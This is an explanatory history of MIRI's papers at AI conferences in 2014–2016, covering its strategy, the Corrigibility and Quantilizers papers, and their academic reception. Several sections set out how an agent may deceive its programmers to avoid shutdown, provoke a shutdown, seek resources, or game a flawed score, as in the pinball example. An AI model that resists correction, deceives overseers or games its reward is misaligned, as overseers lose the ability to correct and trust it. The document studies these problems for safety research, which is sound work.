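# MIRI's papers at mainstream AI conferences, 2014–2016

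## Why did MIRI start presenting papers at AI conferences?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit organisation in Berkeley, California, that studies how to make future AI systems safe, particularly those more intelligent than people. Between 2014 and 2016 its researchers presented papers at three established academic conferences: the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) and the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI). They also spoke at smaller academic meetings. Their subject was AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their operators intend, which MIRI had earlier called "Friendly AI research". Until 2013 MIRI had been known mostly for public events and online essays, so presenting at academic conferences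 was new for it.

Computer scientists give a paper more or less credit according to the review it has passed. A main-track paper has survived a conference's central, competitive peer review. A workshop paper belongs to a smaller meeting attached to the conference, where review is usually lighter and acceptance brings less prestige. A technical report has had no outside review, because the organisation simply releases it. MIRI produced all of these and did not always count them separately: in MIRI's review of 2014, the total of 14 "technical papers/reports" includes a series of blog posts. (MIRI's own "research workshops" were something else again, small working meetings of mathematicians.)

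### From public outreach to mathematics

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Its declared purpose was to create a Friendly, self-improving AI. It ran the Singularity Summit, an annual public conference, from 2006 to 2012, then sold it to Singularity University. It took its present name in January 2013.

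People around the institute had argued for years about academic publishing. In 2011 Luke Muehlhauser, who became executive director that November, first urged the institute to publish in mainstream journals and then posted *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals*. He wrote that journal articles took a lot of time, money and expertise, and that reviewers were averse to novelty. He added that papers on websites seemed to have had more influence, and that it was easier to collaborate with established academics. Some readers disagreed. One pointed out that researchers cannot easily judge papers outside their specialism, so they use peer review as a cue to how seriously to take them.

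In April 2013, MIRI announced in *MIRI's Strategy for 2013* that it would put less effort into public outreach and more into the mathematics of Friendly AI (MIRI, 2013). More prestigious institutes at Oxford and Cambridge had begun doing outreach on the same subject. Research on AI strategy, such as forecasting how the technology might develop, had trouble getting academic "traction" because it rested on assumptions that other researchers might not share. A mathematician with the right background, by contrast, could quickly understand a clearly stated problem and might work on it without caring whether it was socially important.

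In support, Muehlhauser pointed out that within hours of MIRI posting a draft of a recent result, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers and several other professional mathematicians had commented on it. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since a comment takes an evening at most. The measures MIRI listed for 2013 were workshops of four to eight people at about $5,000 each, written explanations of open problems, visiting fellowships and possibly some hiring, but not conference submissions. MIRI's research did speed up. According to its *2013 in Review*, MIRI produced roughly as much public-facing Friendly AI research that year as in all previous years combined.

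### Doubts from outside

MIRI had a credibility problem well before it started presenting papers at AI conferences. In May 2012, Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained on the forum LessWrong why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute. Much of his post concerned the case for Friendly AI. He thought, for example, that software that only displays its answers, as Google Maps displays routes, would be far safer than software that acts on them, and that the institute had neglected this difference.

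The rest of the post was about the organisation, and a reader reposted that part as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*. In it, Karnofsky complained that the institute lacked impressive endorsements, produced few publications per member of staff, and had vague goals such as "publish more papers". He wanted achievements that an outsider could recognise. He suggested better endorsements and useful innovations, preferably ones with commercial value, but did not demand peer review. Muehlhauser, who had seen a draft, generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or that the institute had failed to answer them clearly in writing.

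In October 2013, Karnofsky, Jacob Steinhardt (a graduate student in computer science at Stanford) and Dario Amodei (then a postdoctoral biophysicist there) met Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky. According to the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Karnofsky opened by saying that he, Steinhardt and Amodei often found MIRI's strategy bad, but that he did not really know what MIRI was doing or why. They disagreed partly about how to involve academics. In MIRI's summary (2014), Steinhardt and Amodei held that a description in plain English would be enough, because academics are trained to formalise a problem once they understand it. Yudkowsky did not want to rely on that, and thought MIRI would have to get a problem half or even 80% solved before it could hand the work to anyone else.

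If Yudkowsky was right, MIRI had to write a lot of mathematics before it could expect help from universities. That is a reason to produce technical papers, but it doesn't explain where MIRI chose to publish them.

Steinhardt and Muehlhauser returned to the subject in a conversation on 21 January 2014, which MIRI (2014) published as an edited and paraphrased transcript. Steinhardt thought that "cultural distance" was a bigger obstacle than any missing step in the argument. He advised MIRI to start with familiar claims: people increasingly rely on autonomous systems, badly engineered systems fail, and somebody needs to work out how to prevent unacceptable errors. People can agree with these claims without accepting MIRI's views on self-improving superintelligence. Steinhardt himself rejected some of those views but still considered the problem really important.

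Muehlhauser had already drafted something similar, titled "Trustworthy autonomous programs". He could imagine MIRI changing its communication to be "less alien to the academic world", where most of the research talent was, but he thought this might not be enough. He had learned from MIRI's workshops that people who treat the problems as logic puzzles can work all day on something close to what MIRI cares about and produce nothing useful to it. The people who had contributed most were thinking explicitly about Friendly AI. Steinhardt did not know how to persuade AI researchers that decision theory, one of MIRI's main interests, was relevant to safety, because he doubted that it was.

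The basic difficulty with the later conference papers was already apparent in their conversation. A paper framed for a general AI audience could reach more people, but according to Muehlhauser that was of little use unless they also came to care about why MIRI was asking the question.

### The mid-2014 plan

Five months later, Muehlhauser set out MIRI's goals for the next six to twelve months in *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014). MIRI aimed to produce more Friendly AI research, recruit more Friendly AI researchers, and raise money for both, with a "stretch" fundraising target of $1.7 million for the year.

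Muehlhauser chose the word "recruiting" deliberately. He wrote that most of the planned activities would also help create a research field, but that MIRI would put recruiting first when the two aims conflicted sharply. His reason was that Friendly AI research was best done as a full-time career, and only MIRI offered such jobs.

Muehlhauser also reported that researchers were starting to ask what they and their students could do. He credited other groups' outreach and conversations that Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, had been having at AI conferences. Muehlhauser put the researchers' question this way: "Okay, this looks important, but what is the technical research agenda?" His account is second-hand ("we've heard that") and gives no names or numbers, but it does explain why MIRI spent the following months on an overview of its open problems.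 That research agenda, now known as agent foundations, aims to develop a mathematical theory of reliable reasoning and decision-making before advanced AI exists.

Publishing that overview came first on the list of recruiting tactics. The others were:

- tutorials in many cities;
- a book version of Yudkowsky's online essays on rationality, since the best contributors had tended to read them;
- support for SPARC, a summer camp for mathematically talented teenagers;
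- money for independently organised workshops, under a programme called MIRIx;
- cash prizes for certain results;
- advertisements in *Notices of the AMS* and *Communications of the ACM*, which mathematicians and computer scientists read widely;
- possible collaborations with the University of California, Berkeley.

The plan does not mention submitting work to computer science conferences as a way of finding recruits, although MIRI was prepared to buy advertising space in computer scientists' professional magazine. The section on research does not mention conference papers either, and instead covers workshops for experienced participants, short visits by individual researchers and time for staff to think.

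In October 2014 a Tumblr user called su3su2u1, who had a doctorate in physics and worked in machine learning, criticised MIRI's publication record. The exchange survives in *Tumblr on MIRI*, a Slate Star Codex post by Scott Alexander, who sided with MIRI on some points and disclosed that he had done odd jobs for it years before. The critic counted six peer-reviewed papers and 13 conference presentations on MIRI's website for the organisation's whole existence, and thought that many physics students produce as much on their own by the end of a doctorate. The critic also thought that a series of papers on Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs, looked interesting and probably correct, but nobody had peer reviewed them. The critic called it a "terrible strategic decision" if MIRI was choosing not to submit such work.

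The critic was concerned more with attention than with status. MIRI wanted AI researchers to take up its ideas, and citations are direct evidence of which researchers are doing so. Almost no one cited MIRI's work outside a small circle of institutes that cited one another. Endorsements from famous physicists and entrepreneurs could not make up for the lack of citations.

A MIRI employee whom Alexander calls Robby explained the institute's absence from journals without defending it. He said that MIRI had only recently moved to mathematics and was short of people who could write. It wanted a full-time science writer to turn results into publishable papers. Yudkowsky was slow at formal writing, though Robby believed a mathematics professor had been tutoring him, and two other researchers had been hired only that year. For the rest of 2014 all three were busy writing introductory papers to send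 to Russell and other prominent figures, and preparing material for a conference planned by the Future of Life Institute, a new organisation concerned with AI risk. Alexander also reported that members of a rationalist group in New York defended MIRI more combatively, arguing that universities reward papers over progress and that an institute with independent funding should not compete on those terms.

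MIRI wanted to publish in the autumn of 2014, but writing for the guests at one particular conference was more urgent.

### What changed in 2015

In mid-2014 Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence*, in which he argued at length that machines far more intelligent than people could be catastrophic if their goals were wrong. After that, MIRI had much less need to explain why its field should exist. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held its conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico. The participants included Russell; Thomas Dietterich, the president of AAAI; Francesca Rossi, the president of IJCAI; Elon Musk; and researchers from Google DeepMind. Nate Soares, a former Google employee who had joined MIRI the previous spring, had expected to spend the meeting answering objections, but according to MIRI's *An Astounding Year*, the participants quickly agreed that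 there were hard problems ahead.

An open letter followed, with a document on research priorities that cited MIRI's work extensively. Musk gave $10 million for a grants programme, from which MIRI received $300,000 directly. AAAI held its first workshop on safety and ethics, where Soares spoke. Soares published this account just before a fundraising drive and had good reason to make the year sound important, but the names and sums are specific enough to show that MIRI now had the academic audience it had mostly just hoped for a year earlier.

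In May, Viktoriya Krakovna of the Future of Life Institute announced in *MIRI's New Executive Director* (2015) that Soares would replace Muehlhauser, who was leaving for a research post at GiveWell, Karnofsky's organisation. Soares took over at the start of June. In *Introductions* (2015), he told supporters that he had written a dozen papers in the previous year, six of them for the technical agenda that MIRI compiled for Puerto Rico. One of his top priorities was to enlarge the research team.

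On 11 June Soares answered questions from the public on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do good as efficiently as they can. He said the biggest change under his leadership would probably be "more engagement with the academic mainstream". His default approach to researchers who disagreed with MIRI was to "publish papers, attend conferences" and talk in person when they were in town.

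Someone else asked how MIRI measured its success, and Soares named eleven measures. Five concern academic work: papers written, papers published in conferences or journals, papers published in high-prestige ones, papers written with collaborators, and conferences attended. The others are posts on MIRI's research forum, research associates, people who had attended a workshop, outsiders who had produced a technical result, the size of the research team, and progress on the core technical problems. Soares called that last measure "very fuzzy" and said this was why he also tracked the concrete numbers. Papers and conferences were therefore partly a substitute for measuring research progress, which MIRI had no good way to do directly.

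Publishing more was "very high" on his list of priorities, but the team had to grow before much else could happen. MIRI had three researchers, who were running workshops, assessing recruits, attending conferences, doing research and writing it up. For 2015 he expected a small handful of peer-reviewed papers and a larger handful of technical reports, about the same as the year before, with more and better publications from 2016. He also expected less of the resistance that had led several journals to reject MIRI's work.

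### Stated aims and inferred ones

MIRI's clearest stated reason for going to conferences was contact with academics. Soares gave this reason in June, and in that summer's appeal to donors he wrote of "building more bridges into established academia" while interest in the subject lasted (Soares, 2015). Finding collaborators fits under the same reason, since he counted joint papers as a success in themselves.

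Recruiting is the most consistent aim in the plans, but MIRI tied it to the mathematics and the agenda, and only loosely to conferences. In the appeal, Soares described work on open problems as useful for attracting mathematicians and computer scientists to the subject. One can fairly infer that a conference talk would serve the same end, but Muehlhauser did not make that connection in the mid-2014 plan, where one would most expect to find it.

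MIRI expressed its wish for legitimacy piecemeal, across several plans. In its 2013 strategy, MIRI valued mathematics partly for its academic traction, and Soares counted prestigious venues separately from ordinary ones. None of these plans gives winning respect as the reason for submitting to AAAI or any other conference, so that motive is an inference, though a plausible one given three years of criticism.

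The evidence that MIRI presented papers to win donations is weaker still. When someone asked how he would keep supporters giving, Soares replied that many of them were excited to see MIRI publish peer-reviewed papers and attend conferences. His fundraising appeal then listed "five papers at four conferences" among the past year's achievements. The drive raised $631,957 from 263 donors, more than any previous MIRI drive, although publicity after the Puerto Rico conference may well have contributed more than the papers. MIRI plainly used its papers in fundraising, but nothing Soares said suggests that it wrote any of them for that purpose.

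The order of events also suggests that MIRI did not plan a conference campaign from the start. It turned to mathematics in 2013, which gave it results that a conference could review. In 2014 it planned to recruit, and it wrote its agenda for the people it hoped to persuade in Puerto Rico. Soares made academic engagement a declared policy only after the five conference papers were out. In early 2015, before Soares's declaration, Muehlhauser wrote in MIRI's review of 2014 that the core goal since early 2013 had been to help create a new research field. That account simplifies his plan of June 2014, which put recruiting first wherever the two goals conflicted.

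MIRI still moved consistently toward writing up its research. It held only one research workshop in 2014, partly so that its staff could write up existing results, and an employee wanted a science writer that October, which suggests the same priority. Soares did not present the June 2015 policy as a break with the past. He thought Muehlhauser would probably have pushed in the same direction after growing the research team a bit.

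## What did the papers argue, and where did they appear?

On 25 January 2015, Soares presented *Corrigibility* (2015), which he wrote with Fallenstein and colleagues, at a workshop attached to the AAAI conference in Austin, Texas. According to MIRI's own list of publications, its staff and associates wrote or co-wrote 15 papers for academic meetings between 2014 and 2016. The seven at AAAI or IJCAI, including *Corrigibility*, were all workshop papers. The other eight were main-track papers, two at UAI and six at smaller conferences: Artificial General Intelligence (AGI), Logic, Rationality and Interaction (LORI), and Interactive Theorem Proving (ITP), which is about software that helps people write and check proofs.

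| Paper | Venue | Track |
|---|---|---|
| Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem | AAAI-14 | Workshop |
| Problems of Self-Reference in Self-Improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence | AGI 2014 | Main |
| Corrigibility | AAAI-15 | Workshop |
| Concept Learning for Safe Autonomous AI | AAAI-15 | Workshop |
| Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI | AGI 2015 | Main |
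| Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings | AGI 2015 | Main |
| Reflective Oracles: A Foundation for Game Theory in Artificial Intelligence | LORI 2015 | Main |
| Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL | ITP 2015 | Main |
| Quantilizers | AAAI-16 | Workshop |
| Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals | AAAI-16 | Workshop |
| Defining Human Values for Value Learners | AAAI-16 | Workshop |
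| The Value Learning Problem | IJCAI-16 | Workshop |
| A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem | UAI 2016 | Main |
| Safely Interruptible Agents | UAI 2016 | Main |
| Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test | AGI 2016 | Main |

The organisers' records agree with MIRI's list. The contents pages of two AAAI workshops, *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* and *AI, Ethics, and Society*, together list all five titles from 2015 and 2016. The programme of the IJCAI workshop, the University of Oxford's *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*, lists Soares as speaking on the value learning problem on 9 July 2016, just before the main conference. MIRI announced at the time that a workshop had accepted the AAAI-14 paper. So the critic su3su2u1 was not quite right to say in October 2014 that nobody had reviewed MIRI's work on Löb's theorem, although the critic probably did not have a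 workshop's review in mind.

Two members of the IJCAI workshop's programme committee, Stuart Russell and the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman, had become research advisers to MIRI in 2015. It is unknown whether either of them read Soares's submission.

### The agenda behind the papers

Most of the papers belong to the research agenda that MIRI compiled for Puerto Rico. Soares and Benja Fallenstein, who was then one of MIRI's three researchers, set it out in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014). They posed three problems: how to build an agent that reliably pursues its goals, how to specify good goals formally, and how to ensure the agent helps its programmers correct their mistakes.

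Soares and Fallenstein used chess to explain what they wanted from a theory. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows by necessity from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, a search backwards through the tree of all possible moves. Nobody can build the whole tree, but without the idea of it, it would be hard to explain why a practical shortcut should work. Soares and Fallenstein wanted something similar for general intelligence before anyone built a system that could do great damage. They conceded that application has come before theory in many fields, but argued that theory should come first here because of the stakes, and because they believed a safe system needs some theory that an unsafe one can do without.

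They chose problems that people could make progress on immediately, that few others were studying, that mattered for safety in particular, and that would be risky to leave to AI systems. They left out program verification, although it is important, because many researchers were already working on it.

Reliability takes up the largest part of the agenda, under four headings:

- **Realistic world-models.** The standard theory of learning from observation, due to Ray Solomonoff, treats the learner as separate from the world it observes. A real machine is part of its world.
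- **Decision theory.** What would an ideal procedure for making decisions be?
- **Logical uncertainty.** How should a reasoner assign probabilities to mathematical facts that it has not had the time or computing power to settle? After seeing enough digits of π, for instance, it should guess that 8 and 3 occur equally often, even without a proof.
- **Vingean reflection.** How can an agent reason reliably about another agent more intelligent than itself, such as a successor it is about to build?

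The rest of the agenda is about tolerating human error, which includes corrigibility, and about specifying values.

### The workshop in Austin

The Workshop on AI and Ethics was one of 16 at AAAI-15, according to *Reports on the 2015 AAAI Workshop Series* (2015). Its 14 papers covered subjects including the future of work, teaching ethics through science fiction, and whether a system may lie to persuade someone. A participant described the day in the University of Liverpool's *1st International Conference on AI and Ethics* (2015), whose title calls the workshop a conference. Nearly all the talks on ethical dilemmas used the trolley problem, in which a bystander can divert a train so that it kills one person instead of five. Other speakers discussed a proposed ban on autonomous weapons and when a care robot should report that a patient has stopped taking medicine. The Liverpool group was trying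 to prove that a robot's ethical filter worked as its programmer intended.

Judging by their titles, five of the 14 papers were about the long-term safety of AI. Two were MIRI's, *Corrigibility* and a paper on concept learning by Kaj Sotala, one of its research associates. The others were *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* and *Friendly Artificial Intelligence: The Physics Challenge*. *Motivated Value Selection* grew out of work by Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a co-author of *Corrigibility*.

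Many researchers at the workshop favoured systems that give every option a single number, its utility, and choose the option with the highest. The University of Liverpool participant objected that an AI that is still learning might avoid situations in which a human trainer would make it take a lower-scoring option. The participant cited MIRI's *Corrigibility* as work on this problem, which the paper described in terms the audience already used.

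### Corrigibility

In 2015 programmers could usually stop a faulty system and change it. Soares and colleagues asked what would happen if a system were intelligent enough to prevent them. An agent that maximises a fixed utility function normally does better, by that function, if it keeps running and nobody alters the function. It therefore has a reason to resist correction even if it understands that its programmers made a mistake. A corrigible agent would instead cooperate with its programmers' attempts to correct it.

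Soares and colleagues rejected two obvious remedies. The first is to make the agent uncertain about its goal, so that it keeps learning from people. But an agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction, whatever that turns out to be, may study whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more and still resist anyone who tries to stop it from drugging them. The second is to add penalties for deception, which gives the agent a reason to look for ways of misleading people that the definition of deception doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues thought that such a search was already a sign of bad design, even if it found nothing. They compared adding the penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element.

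They then reduced the problem to a shutdown button. The agent acts once, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. It has two utility functions. Call them N, for normal operation, which is the programmers' first and possibly flawed attempt to write down what they want, and S, which rewards shutting down. The task is to combine N and S so that the agent:

1. shuts down when someone presses the button;
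2. has no incentive to prevent a press;
3. has no incentive to cause one;
4. builds other agents only if they obey the button too;
5. otherwise maximises N.

An example with invented numbers shows why the agent can't simply use N if nobody presses the button and S if somebody does. Suppose the task is worth 10 and the programmers have a 50% chance of pressing the button. The agent could deceive them to cut that chance to 10%, or misbehave on purpose to raise it to 90%, and either way it would lose 1 unit of work on the task. The table gives the expected utility of each option when a shutdown is worth 1, 20 and 10.

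| What the agent does | Shutdown worth 1 | Shutdown worth 20 | Shutdown worth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 5.5 | 15.0 | 10.0 |
| Deceives the programmers to avoid a press | 8.2 | 10.1 | 9.1 |
| Misbehaves to provoke a press | 1.8 | 18.9 | 9.9 |

If shutdown is worth 1, deception is the agent's best option, with an expected value of 8.2 (0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1). If shutdown is worth 20, the agent does better by frightening the programmers into pressing the button. Honest work is the best option only when shutting down and carrying on are worth about the same. Nobody can set that balance permanently, because the value of carrying on changes. If the agent gains money and its task is suddenly worth 50, it again has a reason to avoid shutdown.

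Soares and colleagues therefore tried a variation on a technique of Armstrong's called utility indifference. If someone presses the button, the agent receives S plus a correction term *f*, which depends on its first action *a*:

*f*(*a*) = (expected N if nobody presses, given *a*) − (expected S if somebody presses, given *a*)

For honest work, *f* is 10 − 1 = 9, so a shutdown is worth 1 + 9 = 10, the same as finishing the task. For deception, *f* is 9 − 1 = 8, so both outcomes are worth 9. The agent now gains nothing by changing the odds of a button press, so it will not accept even a tiny loss to do so. It also still shuts down when told to, because *f* is already fixed by the time it takes its second action.

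However, the agent now acts exactly as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery, and including a routine that stops the machines on command would lower its utility by 0.01. Without the routine, a shutdown would be a disaster with a utility of −1,000, but *f* rises to 1,010 to offset the whole loss, so the agent's expected utility is 10 whether or not anyone presses the button. With the routine, its expected utility is 9.99. The agent therefore leaves the routine out, which violates the fourth requirement.

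In the paper's numerical example, a coin landing heads is worth 10 to the agent and tails nothing, so watching the toss is worth 5. The agent can also build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected value of N given no press is 10. The correction term gives the agent the same amount after a press, so building the arm scores 10, even though the coin still lands tails half the time. An agent that could not reach its own button might instead do something destructive after a disappointment, so that people would press the button. The correction term was supposed to remove this sort of incentive.

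"Corrigibility" suggested that a different way of reasoning about "what if" questions might fix the coin problem. It offered less hope for the machinery problem, which comes from the compensation itself. Armstrong's original version avoids that problem, but makes the agent act as though it held false beliefs and accept bad gambles. It is also unclear what shutting down should mean, since an agent halfway through putting up a building could endanger people by stopping all its work at once. For these reasons the paper called the problem "wide open" and added that the eventual solution might look nothing like two utility functions joined together.

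In a review of 2015, MIRI's chief operating officer, Malo Bourgon (2016), reported no big breakthroughs on corrigibility and wondered whether the problem was less tractable than MIRI had thought. A decade later, *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) still found little progress on defining goals that are both useful and corrigible.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, who joined MIRI in August 2015, took a different approach to mistaken goals, which was to have the agent optimise less hard. She presented her paper in a talk at the next AAAI ethics workshop, in Phoenix on 13 February 2016. MIRI's post announcing the paper, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent whose only instruction is to make money on the stock market. A maximiser would follow its best strategy even if that happened to crash the market.

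Taylor's alternative begins with a base distribution, which gives each possible action a probability, such as the chance that a person would take it. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction *q* of the distribution, and picks from that at random. With *q* = 0.1, it chooses from the best tenth of what a person might do. Strange strategies are rare in the base distribution, so they stay fairly rare in the agent's behaviour.

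Keeping only a fraction *q* of the distribution multiplies the probability of any one action by at most 1/*q*. If hidden costs are never negative, the expected hidden cost therefore grows by at most the same factor, which is 10 for *q* = 0.1 and 100 for *q* = 0.01.

Suppose human traders are equally likely to use any of 1,000 strategies, and the most profitable one also causes a crash costing $1 million. Copying the traders has an expected cost of $1,000. A maximiser always picks the disastrous strategy, so it costs $1 million. With *q* = 0.1, the agent chooses at random among the best 100 strategies, so the expected cost is $10,000. With *q* = 0.01, it is $100,000. Lowering *q* therefore increases the agent's expected profit but gives less protection against the crash.

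An older idea, "satisficing", was to have an agent settle for any result above some threshold. The usual objection is that such an agent might build a maximiser, since that is a very good way to get past a threshold. Taylor's agent need not build one, provided that people would hardly ever build one either.

The bound is relative to the base distribution, so if ordinary behaviour already carries a real risk of catastrophe, a limit of ten times that risk is not reassuring. It also limits only the average cost, not the worst case. MIRI acknowledged that quantilizers do badly in repeated games and in settings where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

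Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, found a further gap in Taylor's guarantee. It holds if whatever the designers left out of the utility function can only make things worse, or can help only up to a known limit, but not if it can help without limit. People's harmful actions may be tolerable on average only because other actions bring large benefits that the utility function omits, and a quantilizer can discard the helpful actions and keep the harmful ones.

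Carey also tested the method on three simulated tasks, each with a deliberately misleading score. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to raise its score, exploited the flaw in all three. In the pinball game, it trapped the ball between two bumpers indefinitely. Quantilizers did better than reinforcement learning on all three tasks. They did clearly better than plain imitation of the human players on only one task, making a simulated figure hop, and somewhat worse on the other two. One of those was pinball, the only task to which the guarantee applied. Carey writes in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines, which is more favourable than these results.

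### Papers for AI researchers and papers for logicians

MIRI's other workshop papers from 2015 and 2016 required little specialist knowledge. Sotala's paper on concept learning considered whether an autonomous AI, which may have to act on concepts nobody can define exactly, could learn them the way people do. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares, gave a mathematical model of Stephen Omohundro's argument that an agent with almost any goal can pursue it better with more resources and so has a reason to take them. Soares's New York paper discussed how a system might learn what to value from labelled examples. In the abstract, printed in the University of Oxford's *Abstracts, Ethics for AI Workshop, IJCAI-16, New York*, he warns that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them.

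Most of the papers at AGI, LORI and ITP were written for readers who knew some mathematical logic or theory of computation. The AAAI-14 paper was too. It described programs that read each other's source code and cooperate if they can prove that the other will cooperate. At ITP, Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar presented a computer-checked construction of an endless chain of reasoning systems, each trusting the next, as long as the systems can't keep passing a task on forever.

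The UAI paper on the grain of truth problem, by Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, is also technical, but it addresses a problem from game theory. A player who learns about opponents by weighing hypotheses has to include the true one, which is difficult when the opponent is just as sophisticated and reasoning about the player in turn. The paper's solution uses "reflective oracles", hypothetical devices that answer questions about equally powerful agents without paradox. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, the other UAI paper, was about reinforcement learning, which would have been familiar to many more AI researchers.

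The split does not match MIRI's priorities. According to Malo Bourgon, corrigibility was a mid-level priority in 2015 and value learning a low one, and the year's most important advance was in logical uncertainty. Yet apart from the AAAI-14 paper, hardly anything on the reliability side of the agenda appeared at the AAAI and IJCAI workshops. An AI researcher who knew MIRI only from those meetings would have seen mostly the problems it was spending less time on.

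## How did academics respond, and did the papers bring recruits?

Several journals had rejected MIRI's papers before Soares took over. In June 2015 he attributed the rejections to the papers' "weird AI motivation" and said that until the previous year people had thought alignment research "fairly kooky". He did not name the journals or quote a referee, so this is only MIRI's account.

A year later, in an email that he printed in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016), Soares wrote that he expected new reviewers to respond much as reviewers for IJCAI had. They would find a paper well written and its mathematics correct, but they would not know whether the mathematics had been hard, what problem it addressed or what use it had. Reviewers could respond this way even if they did not find AI safety strange. Soares does not give IJCAI's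 decision, though MIRI had no main-track paper there in these years.

Some researchers kept quiet for social reasons. When MIRI (2016) took questions from the public that October, someone remarked that academics seemed to avoid mentioning the institute. Soares thought this was changing. Several AI researchers, some of them prominent, had told him they had largely shared the safety concerns for some time but had felt uncomfortable saying so until very recently. He thought the Puerto Rico conference had helped and that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper mostly by researchers at Google Brain and OpenAI, might mark the turning point, but he did not credit any of MIRI's own papers.

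The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, thought MIRI was partly to blame. Explaining a grant to MIRI in 2016, it complained of "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic" communication, which it believed had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, or reluctant to work on safety in case people associated them with MIRI. It gave no examples, but its staff had been talking to both MIRI and mainstream researchers for years.

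### Who took up the work

The major-conference paper most similar to "Corrigibility" is "Safely Interruptible Agents", published at UAI 2016 by Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong. It concerns a program that learns by trial and error while a person occasionally stops it. If the interruptions reduce the program's reward, it may learn to prevent them. Orseau and Armstrong defined conditions under which interruptions don't distort the program's learning. They proved that one common method, Q-learning, already meets these conditions and that another needs only a small change. Their problem is much easier than controlling an agent that can deceive its programmers.

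MIRI treated the paper both as its own work and as a sign of outside interest. It lists the paper in *Revisions*, its record of changes to papers it has released. In the October answers, MIRI staff member Rob Bensinger cited the collaboration between DeepMind and Armstrong's institute at Oxford as evidence that MIRI was working on the right problems. But Armstrong was a MIRI research associate and had co-written "Corrigibility", so only Orseau's part in the collaboration counts as outside interest.

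Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley also worked on off switches. It proposed making a machine uncertain about what people want, so that the machine has a reason to let them switch it off. "Corrigibility" had considered uncertainty about goals and found it insufficient, so the two groups disagreed about the remedy. Malo Bourgon nevertheless named the Berkeley group's related work on learning what people want as one reason for new optimism about corrigibility. Russell was by then one of MIRI's advisers, so his interest may have come as much from conversation as from the paper.

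The Future of Life Institute was MIRI's other main source of recognition. It granted MIRI about $300,000 directly, with $250,000 over three years for agent foundations and $49,310 for AI Impacts, a forecasting project. MIRI also administered $36,750 for Ramana Kumar to study self-reference in a theorem prover. MIRI's citations in the research priorities document probably owe more to the agenda it wrote for Puerto Rico than to anything it presented at AAAI.

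Bensinger's list also had unfavourable entries. For example, no leading decision theorist had publicly given MIRI's work on decision theory a significant endorsement, although the subject was one of the institute's oldest interests.

Most of the early uptake came through people MIRI already knew, but there is some sign of interest from people without ties to it, such as the University of Liverpool participant who cited "Corrigibility" after the Austin workshop. Researchers were still working on corrigibility in 2025, when *Corrigibility Transformation* appeared.

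### Open Philanthropy's review

In 2016 Open Philanthropy organised the most thorough outside assessment of MIRI's research. It covered five results from the previous 18 months:

- "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL", the ITP 2015 paper by Fallenstein and Kumar;
- "Optimal Predictors", an unpublished draft by Vanessa Kosoy;
- "Inductive Coherence", a paper about assigning probabilities to mathematical statements;
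- "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays", a paper about predicting the results of long computations;
- a result on "logical induction", which MIRI had not yet written up.

None of the five results was an AAAI workshop paper, and only the HOL paper had appeared at an academic conference, so the verdict doesn't apply directly to "Corrigibility" or Taylor's quantilizers. All five belonged to the reliability side of the agenda, and four concerned logical uncertainty. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff because it wanted to know what another hire would add. It also wanted to avoid older work that MIRI might have done with Paul Christiano, an Open Philanthropy adviser.

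The four technical advisers who took part were Christiano, Christopher Olah, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. Steinhardt and Amodei had questioned MIRI's strategy in 2013. Two advisers read each of the four written papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, its programme officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. Only he and Christiano reviewed logical induction, which MIRI presented to them in person and asked them to keep confidential.

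Overall, the reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy compared the total with what "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years. Its advisers thought a supervised student would do substantially more in that time.

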